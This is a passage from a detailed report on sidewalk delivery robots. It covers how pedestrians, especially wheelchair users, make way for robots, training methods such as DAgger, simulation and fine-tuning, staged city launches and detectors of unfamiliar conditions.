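| Stopped or slowed down | 6 | 0 |
| Sped up | 0 | 2 |
| None | 38 | 18 |
| Total | 95 | 74 |

Pedestrians swerved in 105 of the 169 encounters, or 62%. Judging from the totals in the report, the robots stopped or slowed down in roughly half of the encounters and seldom swerved. A robot that stops has yielded in one sense, but it is still in the path, so the pedestrian has to go around it.

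For *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) watched 25 pedestrians meet Serve's robots in West Hollywood. Eleven veered, five stopped or slowed down, and nine didn't noticeably react. With so few people, the true share who veer could be anywhere from about 24% to 65%. Marohn also reports larger detours on narrow sidewalks and stronger reactions to robots that came head-on, but grouping 25 people by sidewalk width leaves only a few in each group.

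Counts like these can miss the small adjustments pedestrians make for robots. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, analysed about 12 hours of video of Starship's robots in two English towns, Milton Keynes and Northampton. Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamppost to let a robot through. Another pedestrian, hemmed in between a robot and a lamppost, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A window cleaner stopped work to make room, then told the robot to hurry up and gave it a small kick when it slowed down. Hardly any of this would appear in a company's incident records. The study examines a few encounters closely, so it can't show how often such adjustments happen.

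*Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) analysed 117 TikTok videos found by searching for delivery robots together with the word "lost" or "why". Those searches favour robots in trouble, so the videos can't show how often problems occur, but they do show some of what can go wrong. In one, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way around a robot, while a man stepped off the sidewalk.

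None of these studies reports how often the same pedestrians would have moved aside for another person. People constantly adjust their paths on a busy sidewalk, so 62% doesn't by itself show that robots leave more of the adjusting to others than a human pedestrian would. The cameras in Flagstaff could have supplied the comparison if someone had also counted how often two people on course to collide both moved and how often only one did.

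### How stepping aside could affect what a robot learns

If most people step aside, a fleet's recordings will mostly show robots driving straight past pedestrians. A policy trained to imitate those recordings would have few examples of yielding to learn from. This is an inference, because none of the field studies examined the robots' training data or tested what their policies had learned.

Suppose 1,000 recordings show a pedestrian walking straight toward the robot. In 950 of them, the pedestrian steps aside and the operator keeps driving at full speed. In the other 50, the operator stops as a precaution while the pedestrian is still four metres away. If nothing in the image at that distance shows which pedestrians will move, a policy trained to minimise squared error learns to drive at the average speed, which is 95% of full speed.

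In every recording where the robot is moving and a pedestrian is one metre away, the pedestrian has already stepped aside. The policy therefore has no example of what to do when the robot is still moving and someone is right in front of it. This could explain the low success rates of MIMIC and OpenPilot in SidewalkBench's head-on scenes, but so could a shortage of pedestrians in the training data.

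The cost would fall mainly on people who can't step aside or don't know that the robot is there. Let *s* be the probability that a pedestrian steps aside in time, and *r* the probability that the robot yields when the pedestrian doesn't. Then

P(conflict) = (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose the robot yields 80% of the time when a pedestrian doesn't step aside. If 95% of people on foot step aside, they have a conflict in 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, of encounters. If wheelchair users on the same narrow sidewalk can step aside only 30% of the time, they have a conflict in 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, of encounters. An audit of only the robot's behaviour would find no difference between the groups, because it yields to both at the same rate. The overall conflict rate, 1.03% if one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, wouldn't reveal the difference either.

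The campus study gives some reason to doubt the inference. Robots there stopped or slowed down in about half of the close encounters, so recordings from a fleet like that would contain many examples of yielding. But a policy that imitated them would mostly learn to stop and wait, leaving the pedestrian to work out how to get past.

Other explanations could account for what the observers saw without any learning from recordings. Kiwibot's robots in Pittsburgh appear to have followed a simple rule, which was to stop when someone is close and go when they have moved. A robot with that rule will make people walk around it wherever it operates, whatever data its maker has collected. (San José didn't allow the robots to record anything during its pilot, so those encounters can't have trained a later policy.)

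The sidewalk itself may limit how a robot can make way for pedestrians. A person can briefly step off a kerb to let someone pass, but a small wheeled robot may not be able to get back up. Broken pavement hampers robots as it does people on foot, according to Streetsblog's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* (2022). A robot that has to steer around cracks has less room to avoid people.

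Remote operators are another possible cause. An operator watching delayed video from a low camera may find it safer to stop than to steer around someone. Pelikan and colleagues didn't observe the operators, so they couldn't tell which movements came from a person and which from software. If operators usually wait for pedestrians to move, a policy trained on their driving will copy that, even if the recordings include many people who don't step aside.

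An engineer could test the inference by training two policies on equal amounts of data. One would learn from ordinary fleet recordings, and the other from recordings in which half of the head-on encounters are replaced with staged ones, where the pedestrian keeps walking straight and the operator steers around them. The engineer would then test both policies on pedestrians who don't move. If the policy trained with staged encounters yields much more often, the ordinary recordings were part of the problem. If the two yield equally often, the cause is probably elsewhere, perhaps in a hand-written rule that overrides both policies.

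### Pedestrians who can't make way

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, was crossing a road in Pittsburgh when a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp and blocked her way onto the sidewalk. After she described the encounter online, the company briefly took the robot off the streets, but some people accused her of whining, since no car had hit her.

The robot didn't touch Ackerman, so an audit of collisions would have counted the encounter as a success. The danger came from the robot stopping, which is a sidewalk robot's standard response to uncertainty. Weinberg and colleagues spoke to another wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, who had met a Kiwibot on a crosswalk during the later pilot. She gave the robots five out of five for safety because they stop and don't move again until the other person has moved. The two accounts are compatible because a stationary robot is easy to avoid on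 a wide crosswalk, but on a ramp it may block the only way off the road.

In interviews about sidewalk robots, 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of them wheelchair users, raised similar concerns. Five said they would back up or leave the sidewalk if a robot didn't make room, and three said they would move onto grass or uneven ground. One pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. Some worried that a robot would stop where their wheelchair needed to go, and turning a manual wheelchair takes effort and precision. The participants answered after seeing pictures and a video, so their answers show what they expected, not how often it happens. They averaged 32 years old, so the interviews are weak evidence about older people.

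The same researchers interviewed robot developers. One engineer said her company starts with work that has a high impact for little effort. A company that measures impact by the number of people affected will keep putting off features for wheelchair users.

In September 2025 a delivery robot and a mobility scooter collided in West Hollywood, where Marohn had watched pedestrians veer around Serve's robots. One collision isn't enough to tell whether scooter users face a higher risk than people on foot. An investigator would also need to know how many scooter users had met the robots without colliding, and how many of those had stopped or left the sidewalk to avoid a collision.

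To step aside for a robot, a blind pedestrian would need to hear it, recognise the sound and work out which way the robot was going. None of the field studies reports what happened to blind pedestrians. Starship's robots on the Flagstaff campus were less than two feet tall and chirped when a person was close. Gehrke and colleagues warn that this sound may come too late for wheelchair users, cyclists and others who move faster than people on foot. Even people who can see a robot may not be able to predict its movements. Pelikan and colleagues filmed one that braked abruptly at some markings on the ground, with no obstacle in sight, and the pedestrian behind it nearly fell.

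Children often walk up to the robot instead of making way for it. In Pittsburgh, a robot stopped a foot or two from a mother and four children. The children gathered around it and stayed for over a minute, although the mother kept telling them to move on. Another time, two boys pushed and pulled a robot about two feet, then stood in front of a second one. When a robot stops for children, they have time to handle it, and meanwhile everyone else has to get past the group.

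In 2015, Brščić and colleagues built a robot that used people's height to identify children who might abuse it, and moved away from them toward other people. Weinberg and colleagues doubt that this would work on a narrow sidewalk, where there may be no room to turn away and nobody else nearby. Height is also an unreliable sign of age, because the head of an adult in a wheelchair is about as high as a schoolchild's. A sidewalk robot with the same rule might therefore avoid wheelchair users too. That could give them more space on a wide sidewalk, but it could also make the robot turn around or stop whenever one of them approached.

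### A test with matched encounters

None of these field studies compares how the robots behaved toward pedestrians of different ages, sexes or abilities. Marohn asks for larger studies comparing pedestrians' own reactions by age and gender, which would be a start. No public study appears to measure a deployed sidewalk robot's behaviour by demographic group.

Observing robots on ordinary streets yields too few encounters with pedestrians who use wheelchairs or other mobility equipment. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, the 169 pedestrian encounters in Flagstaff most likely included no wheelchair users. Weinberg and colleagues recorded whether pedestrians used mobility equipment and rarely saw anyone who did. People who find robots difficult may also avoid the streets where robots operate, so an observer would never see the encounters that matter most to them.

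A company could stage encounters between the robot and the wheelchair, scooter and cane users it recruits for its detection audit, along with blind people, older people with walking frames, and a comparison group of adults on foot. Every participant meets the robot head-on beside a pole, at a kerb ramp, on a crosswalk, and from behind while the robot is moving. The tester keeps the sidewalk width, the light and the robot's starting speed the same for every group. Participants travel at their normal speed, and the tester can then compare those with similar speeds to see whether speed explains any difference in how the robot behaves.

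The tester should record at least four things in each encounter:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Yielding | whether the robot slowed, stopped or turned before the person had to |
| Passing distance | the smallest gap, measured from footrests, canes and walking frames as well as from the body |
| Time blocked | how many seconds the person had to wait, or move at less than half their normal speed |
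| Leaving the sidewalk | whether the person had to go onto the road, grass or a driveway |

These measures have to stay separate because a robot can do well on one by doing badly on another. If it stops on a ramp three metres ahead of a wheelchair user, it has yielded and kept its distance, but it is blocking her way off the road.

Post-encroachment time would be a poor substitute for them. The measurement starts only when the first party leaves the spot, so it excludes the time the robot spent blocking the way. If a robot sits on a ramp for 30 seconds and the wheelchair user arrives four seconds after it leaves, the encounter counts as normal. If she gives up and takes another route, the measure leaves out the encounter.

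Participants should go through each encounter twice. In the first run they behave as they normally would, which shows how much they do to avoid a conflict. In the second they keep to their line until they reach a mark on the ground, where they stop if the robot hasn't yielded. This shows what the robot does when nobody makes way for it, which corresponds to *r* in the formula above. With only the first run, a robot could seem to treat wheelchair users well just because they had learned to wait for it at a distance. For children, a moving dummy is safer than asking a real child to keep walking toward a robot, but the tester must first check that the robot detects the dummy as a person.

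The company's remote operators should work as usual, without knowing which encounters are part of the test. The tester should log who was controlling the robot at each moment. If the robot gives wheelchair users enough room only when an operator takes over, the company needs to know how long that takes and whether it will have enough operators after the launch.

Suppose the robot yields to 95% of people on foot and 80% of wheelchair users. The test needs about 75 independent encounters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated encounters with the same person provide less information than encounters with different people. If each participant meets the robot five times in a given situation, and the results for one person have a correlation of 0.2, the company needs about 27 people per group.

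Seventy-five independent encounters are enough to find a large difference in yielding, but not to rule out rarer problems. If no wheelchair user has to leave the sidewalk in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as 4%. At that rate, someone who meets three robots a day would have to leave the sidewalk nearly once a week.

The results also depend on how people walk in the test city. Marohn lists local norms, sidewalk width and crowding among the reasons findings from West Hollywood may not hold elsewhere. Before the robots arrive in a new city, the company should film people passing each other there and measure which side they choose and how much space they leave. A gap that is normal on a crowded shopping street may feel threatening on a quiet residential one.

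The passing side matters most for people who can't change course quickly. If the robot picks the wrong side, someone on foot can step to the other side. A manual wheelchair user has to stop, turn and start again, and may find the robot in the way again if it has also changed sides. Pedestrians in Gold Coast may tend to keep left, so the test for a launch there should include encounters in which the participant moves left first, even if the robot has already passed the same test in Los Angeles.

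## Training for more places

A company whose robot fails these tests can record data in more places, teach the policy to recover from its mistakes, train it in simulation, or fine-tune it for one city. Researchers have tried all four methods but have seldom tested them by moving a robot from one city to another.

### More places or more hours

A growing fleet adds hours and cities at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from its results which of the two helped. Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University separated the two effects in 2024, using robot arms. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, in many places and with many objects, and tested the policies in new places with new objects. Performance followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects, so each doubling removed about the same fraction of the remaining error. More demonstrations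 in the same place helped up to a point and then made almost no difference. Using these findings, four people collected data for two tasks in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics company, ran a similar test in 2025 on π0.5, a model for wheeled robots with arms that tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The company trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes and tested them in homes that weren't in the training data. It also trained a version on data from the test homes for comparison. The version trained on about 100 homes did roughly as well as the one trained on the test homes, so being in an unfamiliar home no longer hurt its performance much. But most of π0.5's training examples came from other robots and from the web, and the model did worse when the company left out the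 data from other robots, so data from 100 homes alone would probably not have been enough.

*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, the study with street trials in several countries, found much the same on sidewalks. Doubling the number of training locations cut navigation errors by about 15%, while more recordings from the same locations soon stopped helping. At that rate, halving the errors takes about 4.3 doublings (0.85^4.3 ≈ 0.5), or 19 times as many locations. A company with data from six metropolitan areas would need data from more than 110, assuming the areas differ from each other about as much as the study's locations did.

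No company will open in 110 metropolitan areas just to improve its data, but a company can record in a city without delivering there. Recording for ten hours in each of 100 cities, with a remotely driven robot or a phone on a rollator, would produce 1,000 hours, as much as OpenPilot's training data in SidewalkBench. If Lin's result carries over to sidewalks, those hours should prepare a policy for a new city much better than 1,000 hours from Los Angeles would. They would still include few rare encounters. At 100 pedestrians an hour, with one in 500 using a wheelchair, ten hours in a city would include about two wheelchair users.

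### DAgger

Recordings from a hundred cities can still lack recoveries if good operators made all of them. The classic remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. It works like this:

1. Train a policy on an expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record every scene it reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake. In early rounds the expert may share control.
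3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those scenes.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain the policy.
5. Repeat, and keep the version that does best on validation data.

After a few rounds, the training data include the situations that the policy's own errors lead to. If the expert can recover quickly from those situations and the policy can learn to imitate the expert's answers well, the policy's total error grows in proportion to the length of the trip rather than to the square of that length.

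On a sidewalk, step 2 means letting a half-trained robot roll toward the road. Step 3 is awkward too, because people find it hard to say how they would steer when they can't feel the robot respond. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the human take over whenever they see fit and learns from what they do. Delivery companies' remote operators already do something similar, but they correct only the mistakes they notice, in the cities where the robots already work.

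### MIMIC's artificial recoveries

MIMIC creates examples of recovery without letting a robot drift. It starts with an ordinary recording from the CoS dataset, estimates how far away everything in the video is, and uses those distances to build a cloud of coloured points in three dimensions. It then shifts the robot's path to one side, or forward or backward along the route, and renders what the camera would have seen from the shifted positions. The policy learns from these images to follow the rest of the shifted path, which rejoins the original one.

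The size of the shift follows half a sine wave:

shift(τ) = α · sin(πτ / 56)

Here α is the largest shift and τ is the frame number in a 56-frame clip at five frames per second. The policy receives the first 16 frames and has to predict the other 40. The shift peaks at frame 28, so the formula, taken literally, trains the policy to keep drifting for another 2.4 seconds before it turns back. The extra drift is only about a fifth of α, but on a narrow sidewalk an engineer would probably want the peak to come earlier.

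The method adds no new places, and the pedestrians in a shifted clip walk as they did in the original, whatever the robot does. He and colleagues also used a relighting model to change the lighting, which adds some visual variety but no new kerbs.

MIMIC was tested on four routes of 20, 20, 50 and 400 metres, by day and by night, with a pedestrian crossing the robot's path twice on each route. It was compared with CityWalker, a navigation model trained largely on web videos, before and after fine-tuning on CoS.

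| Policy | One-second error on recordings | Reached the goal | Avoided the pedestrian | Interventions (400 m route) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityWalker | 1.125 m | 0.55 | 0.18 | 19 |
| CityWalker, fine-tuned | 0.353 m | 0.70 | 0.29 | 11 |
| MIMIC | 0.342 m | 0.90 | 0.76 | 4 |

In the open-loop test on recordings, the accuracy of fine-tuned CityWalker and MIMIC differed by only about 1 cm, yet MIMIC avoided more than twice as many pedestrians. Based on the open-loop test alone, an engineer would have had little reason to prefer MIMIC.

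The paper doesn't state how many trials there were, but the rates fit only 20 attempts to reach the goal (11, 14 and 18 successes) and 17 encounters with pedestrians (3, 5 and 13 avoided). If those are the real numbers, chance probably doesn't explain MIMIC's advantage over fine-tuned CityWalker in avoiding pedestrians, but it could easily explain the difference in reaching the goal. All the pedestrians crossed the robot's path, a type of encounter that MIMIC also handled fairly well in SidewalkBench. The trials therefore provide little evidence about head-on encounters, where it nearly always failed in SidewalkBench.

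The trials also can't show how much the artificial recoveries contributed, because MIMIC and CityWalker have different architectures too. Testing MIMIC without the recoveries on the same streets would have measured their contribution. For the FlowPilot paper, He and colleagues later retrained both models on the same 300 hours of data and tested them in simulation, where CityWalker succeeded in 28% of runs and MIMIC in 25%. If the retraining left out the artificial recoveries, this suggests that they were responsible for much of MIMIC's advantage on the street. If it included them, the advantage may not be very robust.

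### When corrections make a policy worse

The same paper contains a warning for companies that plan to learn from every intervention. The researchers tried several ways of using corrections in simulation to improve FlowPilot, which had been trained by imitation. A path-planning program made the corrections in place of a human operator. Each version then drove 300 trials on 20-metre stretches of sidewalk with obstacles.

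| Version | Success | Collisions | Left the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 42% | 43% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| Preference tuning | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Preference tuning, not held close to the old policy | 29% | 50% | 18% |

Both DAgger variants reduced collisions but made the robot leave the sidewalk far more often, probably because the corrections come from moments when the planner steered the robot away from something it was about to hit. A policy that learns too much from those moments will swerve when it should go straight. The original DAgger helps prevent this by also training on all the earlier data.

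Preference tuning uses each correction as a comparison. FlowPilot chooses among a set of typical paths, so every intervention provides a pair: the path the operator took, with probability *p*⁺ under the policy, and the path the policy was about to take, with probability *p*⁻. In its simplest form, the training loss is

loss = log(1 + *p*⁻/*p*⁺)

If the policy gives its own path a probability of 0.6 and the operator's path 0.1, the loss is log 7, or 1.95. The loss falls to 0.69 when the two paths are equally likely, and keeps falling as the operator's path becomes the more likely one. A second term penalises the policy for moving away from its old behaviour in general. Without that term, success was 13 percentage points lower than before any corrections, as the last row of the table shows.

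On 16 real street routes totalling about 2.8 km, preference tuning reduced the share of the distance driven by an operator from 2.0% to 1.2% and roughly halved the number of takeovers. If the corrections came from the same neighbourhoods as the test routes, part of that gain may not carry over to other places.

### Practice in simulation

A policy can also learn from its own mistakes in simulation, where collisions do no damage. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy called S2E on 100 hours of video from various robots, then used reinforcement learning to train it further in simulated streets. The policy earned rewards for reaching the goal, staying near the middle of the sidewalk and moving smoothly, and received penalties for collisions.

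Simulated images look different from real ones, so a policy that practises for long enough can lose its ability to interpret a real camera. To prevent this, the researchers froze the trained network and added a copy of the layers that relate the robot's possible paths to the scene. Only the copy learns, and its contribution passes through a gate that starts at zero:

new output = old output + gate × output of the copy

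The policy therefore starts practice driving exactly as it did before. With the gated copy, its success rate among obstacles rose from 42% before practice to 57%. When the researchers instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the layers that choose the movement, the rate fell slightly, to 39%.

They tested S2E in 26 scenes reconstructed from real places:

| Scene | Success before practice | Success after | Collisions per run before | Collisions per run after |
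|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 65% | 82% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Obstacles | 42% | 57% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Pedestrians | 63% | 74% | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| Both | 40% | 51% | 2.22 | 1.58 |

In the benchmark, a run counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal with fewer than three collisions. A delivery company would count a run with even one collision as a failure. By that standard, the result in the third row is poor, since practice reduced collisions in the pedestrian scenes by only 7%.

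He and colleagues found that tripling the offline training data from 250,000 to 750,000 samples raised success by 2 points, while practice through reinforcement learning raised it by 15. They take this as evidence that practice can overcome the limits of adding data. But if the extra samples came from the same collection of recordings, the comparison shows only that more samples from that collection help little, as we would expect from Lin's study, not how much training in three times as many places would have helped.

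Practice helped on real streets. In 25 scenarios with five runs each, a wheeled robot's success rate rose from 32% to 51%, and a four-legged robot's rose from 34% to 55%. There were no pedestrians in these runs.

The layout of the simulated streets also matters. When the researchers replaced randomly scattered objects with more realistic street layouts, S2E's success rate among obstacles rose from 47% to 57%. Since only the layout changed, this gain suggests that a company should think as carefully about which streets it simulates as about how long the policy practises there.

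### Mixing real and simulated data

Another way to keep a policy from drifting toward simulation is to go on training it with real data while it practises. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, did this with a robot arm at a table. (VLA models turn images and written instructions into movements.) They first trained each model on 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task together with 1,000 simulated ones. Then they let it practise in simulation while minimising

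total loss = practice loss + β · imitation loss on the real demonstrations

where β sets how strongly the real demonstrations hold the policy in place. These are the average success rates over four real tasks:

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, plus practice with the real-data term | 64.0% | 66.1% |

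When the researchers removed the real demonstrations from both stages, π0.5 picked up and placed an object in only 6.3% of real trials, compared with 81.3% when the demonstrations were included. Even with heavily randomised textures, simulation-only training reached just 10.9%. This gives sidewalk companies reason to doubt that synthetic streets can replace real ones, although a better simulator might narrow the gap. Shi and colleagues also tested unfamiliar objects and starting positions, where their method held up best, but they never moved the table to another room.

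Synthetic data can also displace too much of the real data in a training set. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited videos of robot arms to change the background and lighting, then mixed them with the originals in different proportions. The policy's accuracy under unfamiliar conditions did not rise steadily with the share of edited video, and some mixtures made training less stable. A company that generates snowy versions of its Los Angeles recordings should therefore try several proportions and test each one on real snow.

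### Rehearsing two encounters

Simulation can supply encounters that a fleet seldom records. Liu and colleagues chose the two SidewalkBench pedestrian scenarios with the worst results, sharing a crosswalk and responding to a stop gesture. For each, a planning program produced 500 successful demonstrations in simulation. The researchers fine-tuned FlowPilot on these demonstrations but froze the part that processes images.

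| Encounter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared crosswalk, simulation | 13.6% | 69.0% |
| Shared crosswalk, street | 0% | 40% |
| Stop gesture, simulation | 0% | 49.0% |
| Stop gesture, street | 0% | 50% |

The street figures come from ten trials per encounter at two locations, so the true success rate after fine-tuning could be anywhere from about 12% to 74% for the crosswalk and 19% to 81% for the gesture. Even so, an improvement from 0 to 9 successes in 20 trials is very unlikely to be due to chance. A robot that fails six times in ten on a crosswalk with pedestrians isn't ready to cross alone. But generating 1,000 simulated demonstrations takes little work compared with staging the same encounters on the street.

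Liu and colleagues published no results for the other scenarios after the fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the robot learned to recognise the gesture. A robot passes the gesture test if it stops within three metres of the person, which it could do by learning to stop for anyone who stands in front of it. SidewalkBench has a scenario that would reveal this, in which a person simply stands on the sidewalk and the robot has to get past. FlowPilot succeeded in 60.2% of runs before the fine-tuning. If that figure dropped sharply afterwards, the robot would have learned to stop for anyone in its way, and it would be more likely to get stuck in front of people waiting for a bus.

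### Fine-tuning for one city

Fine-tuning on recordings from the launch city can teach a policy local habits that data from elsewhere won't, such as which side people pass on. For Gold Coast, an engineer could also mirror the American recordings and their steering commands, so that people who kept right appear to keep left. Mirroring would also reverse the text on signs, but this probably matters little if the policy doesn't use the text.

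Good measurements of fine-tuning for a single city are scarce. The FlowPilot experiments come close, but they changed the robot rather than the city. On two simulated robots with different cameras and handling, the original policy's success rate fell from 42% to 29% and 24%. Preference tuning on corrections from each robot raised these rates to 44% and 35%, recovering all of the loss on the first robot and a little over half on the second.

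Training on Boston alone may make the robot perform worse elsewhere. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors in Boston, and nothing in the data penalises a change that increases errors in Los Angeles. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Shi and colleagues saw a version of it when success on the real robot fell substantially after they dropped the real demonstrations from the practice stage.

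A company can run a separate copy of the policy in each city, so it hardly matters if the Boston copy forgets what Los Angeles bus stops look like. Forgetting is dangerous when it affects rare things that the policy learned in one city but could encounter in any. Suppose a fleet has recorded 300 wheelchair users across 20 cities, but only four appear in 20 hours of Boston recordings. After fine-tuning on the Boston recordings alone, the policy may drive more smoothly there but yield less reliably to wheelchair users. Ordinary test drives in Boston would almost certainly miss the change, because they too would include only a few wheelchair users.

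Local training should use the safeguards that worked in the experiments above, which are freezing most of the network, penalising departures from the old policy, and keeping older data in the mix. An engineer could, for example, draw half of every training batch from other cities and include the rare encounters in that half. The company should also keep a fixed set of such encounters from all its cities and test every local copy on it. Testing 20 copies is a lot of work, which is one argument for a single policy that takes the city as an input.

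### Fleet data or maps and rules

Serve's and Coco's executives expect data from their fleets to help their robots work in new cities. The best public evidence for this is probably the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which OpenPilot's failures roughly halved each time its sidewalk data quadrupled. The π0.5 result also supports the executives' view, because it suggests that a robot trained in enough places can perform almost as well in unfamiliar places as in familiar ones.

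Between 10 and 1,000 hours of training data, failures fell in proportion to hours^(−0.523). If that trend continued, the 130-fold reduction needed to finish nine in ten 2 km deliveries without help would take about 11 million hours of data, or 130^(1/0.523) ≈ 11,000 times OpenPilot's 1,000 hours. Serve's robots were available for a total of 6,676 hours a day at the end of 2025. A fleet recording for that many hours a day could collect the data in about four and a half years.

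But the estimate is very sensitive to the exponent, which was only 0.33 between 100 and 300 hours and 0.81 between 300 and 1,000 hours. The fleet would need about two months at the higher exponent and almost a thousand years at the lower one. The calculation also assumes that new hours keep adding new places at the same rate, which won't happen if the fleet stays in the same cities.

The other camp prefers to give the robot a map, write some of its behaviour as explicit rules, and keep it out of places it can't handle. The best evidence for this approach comes from Waymo's robotaxis, which drive only in areas the company has mapped in detail. In 2025 Waymo researchers reported that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The company was evaluating its own product. Its cars also rely on lidar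 and very large learned models, so the maps and boundaries explain only part of the result. Still, no sidewalk robot that works without maps and boundaries has a comparable record.

Researchers who build sidewalk policies object that maps go out of date, because sidewalks change with every construction site and parked scooter. He and colleagues argue that keeping reliable maps is costly, and their policies steer by camera, using GPS only to indicate where to go. Coco nevertheless maps each new city before it opens there, so a company can combine maps with learned policies. The map can record where the ramps are, while the policy handles obstacles such as parked scooters. Neither a map nor a boundary shows how a pedestrian will react.

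An engineer can read explicit rules and predict how a robot following them will behave in another city. Kiwibot's rule of stopping whenever someone came close seems to have kept its robots mostly out of trouble on Pittsburgh's quiet routes. But a rule can also fit one place too closely, as Serve's cautious routing did in Miami Beach. Stopping whenever someone comes close is also the wrong rule on a kerb ramp.

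Restricting where robots operate can reduce failures as much as training on far more data. Suppose 80% of failures happen on 20% of the streets. If the robots avoid those streets, the failure rate on the rest is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of the original average. With failures halving each time the data quadruple, a company would need 16 times as much data to get the same improvement by training.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that conventional engineering and learning from data belong together. Engineering makes a robot reliable enough to do useful work, and the robot then collects training data as it works. This argument has a gap for sidewalk robots, because robots that avoid difficult streets collect no data there. A company would have to send robots to those streets without deliveries, with operators driving, to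 collect data that might eventually let it stop avoiding them.

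## Launching in a new city and learning from what happens there

A cautious company entering a new city hands over control to the policy in stages, and decides beforehand what evidence would justify each one.

### Five stages of a launch

The launch starts with a survey in which staff record the streets where the company hopes to deliver. They list what they find, such as ramps, glass, tram tracks and which side people pass each other on, and compare the list with the training data. The company can move on once every common feature either has plenty of examples in the data or appears only on streets the robots will avoid. If 300 randomly chosen blocks have no tram tracks, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 1% of all blocks have them.

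Next, remote operators make real deliveries with the policy switched off. This tests the rest of the system, including whether the wheels can handle the kerbs and the data connection works between tall buildings. If a person can't drive a route without getting in pedestrians' way, the company should drop that route. The operators' driving also provides local recordings.

In the third stage the operators still drive, but the policy runs at the same time and engineers compare its choices with the operators' choices. At five decisions a second, an hour of driving gives 18,000 comparisons, most of them on clear sidewalk. An agreement rate of 99% would leave 180 disagreements, which could all occur in the few moments when the choice matters. It is better to count each pedestrian, ramp or crosswalk as one case and have someone review every large disagreement. If the policy makes no dangerous choice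 in 300 encounters, the true rate of dangerous choices is probably below 1%. This is still an open-loop test, the kind in which MIMIC and fine-tuned CityWalker looked almost identical, so a good result justifies only a trial with an attendant walking beside the robot.

The policy then drives a few routes, first with the attendant and later with one remote operator per robot. The company can now repeat the matched encounters with wheelchair, scooter and cane users in the new city. The robot must drive about 300 km without needing rescue from danger before the company can be confident that such rescues happen less than once per 100 km. Much of that evidence no longer applies when engineers change the software.

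Finally, the company widens the service. It should change one thing at a time (the streets, the hours, the number of robots or the number of robots per operator), so that it can trace any rise in failures to a cause. Adding robots can cause failures that a trial with a single robot can't reveal. On 31 August 2026 a cluster of Coco's robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* places the scene in Lincoln Park. Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

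### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Even a careful survey will miss things, so the robot needs a way to detect unfamiliar conditions while it drives. Engineers can train several copies of the policy and have the robot raise an alarm when the copies disagree. They can also measure how far the current image is from the training images, using the numbers a neural network produces to represent each image. Either method produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the robot stops or calls an operator.

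A policy can succeed in conditions unlike its training data, so a detector that measures only distance from that data can raise false alarms. In a Stanford thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested detectors on two simulated robots closing a box together. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but all three distance-based detectors raised a false alarm on every success. A sidewalk robot with such a detector might stop constantly during its first winter.

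The thesis presents an alternative called STAC, which measures how consistent the policy's successive plans are. Many policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few, and then plan again. If a robot plans ten movements and carries out two, its next plan covers the remaining eight again. These policies are partly random, so STAC draws a batch of possible plans each time and computes a statistical distance *D* between the old and new batches over the movements they share. A robot that keeps switching between passing a pole on the left and on the right will produce large distances. STAC adds them up over the run:

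η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

STAC raises an alarm when its score, η, exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, an engineer records successful runs and takes, for example, the 95th percentile of their final scores. A new successful run under the same conditions should trigger a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. In the box-closing test, one version of STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs.

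The guarantee needs enough calibration runs. Even if the engineer sets the threshold at the highest score from *M* runs, a new successful run has a 1/(*M* + 1) chance of exceeding it. Getting that chance down to 5% takes at least 19 runs. Agia's trial, in which a real robot pushed a chair under a table, used ten, so the lowest chance it could guarantee was about 9%.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on a sidewalk, because deliveries are long. Suppose an engineer calibrates STAC on one-minute stretches of driving, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each. A 2 km delivery takes about 28 minutes, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a flawless delivery is

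1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%

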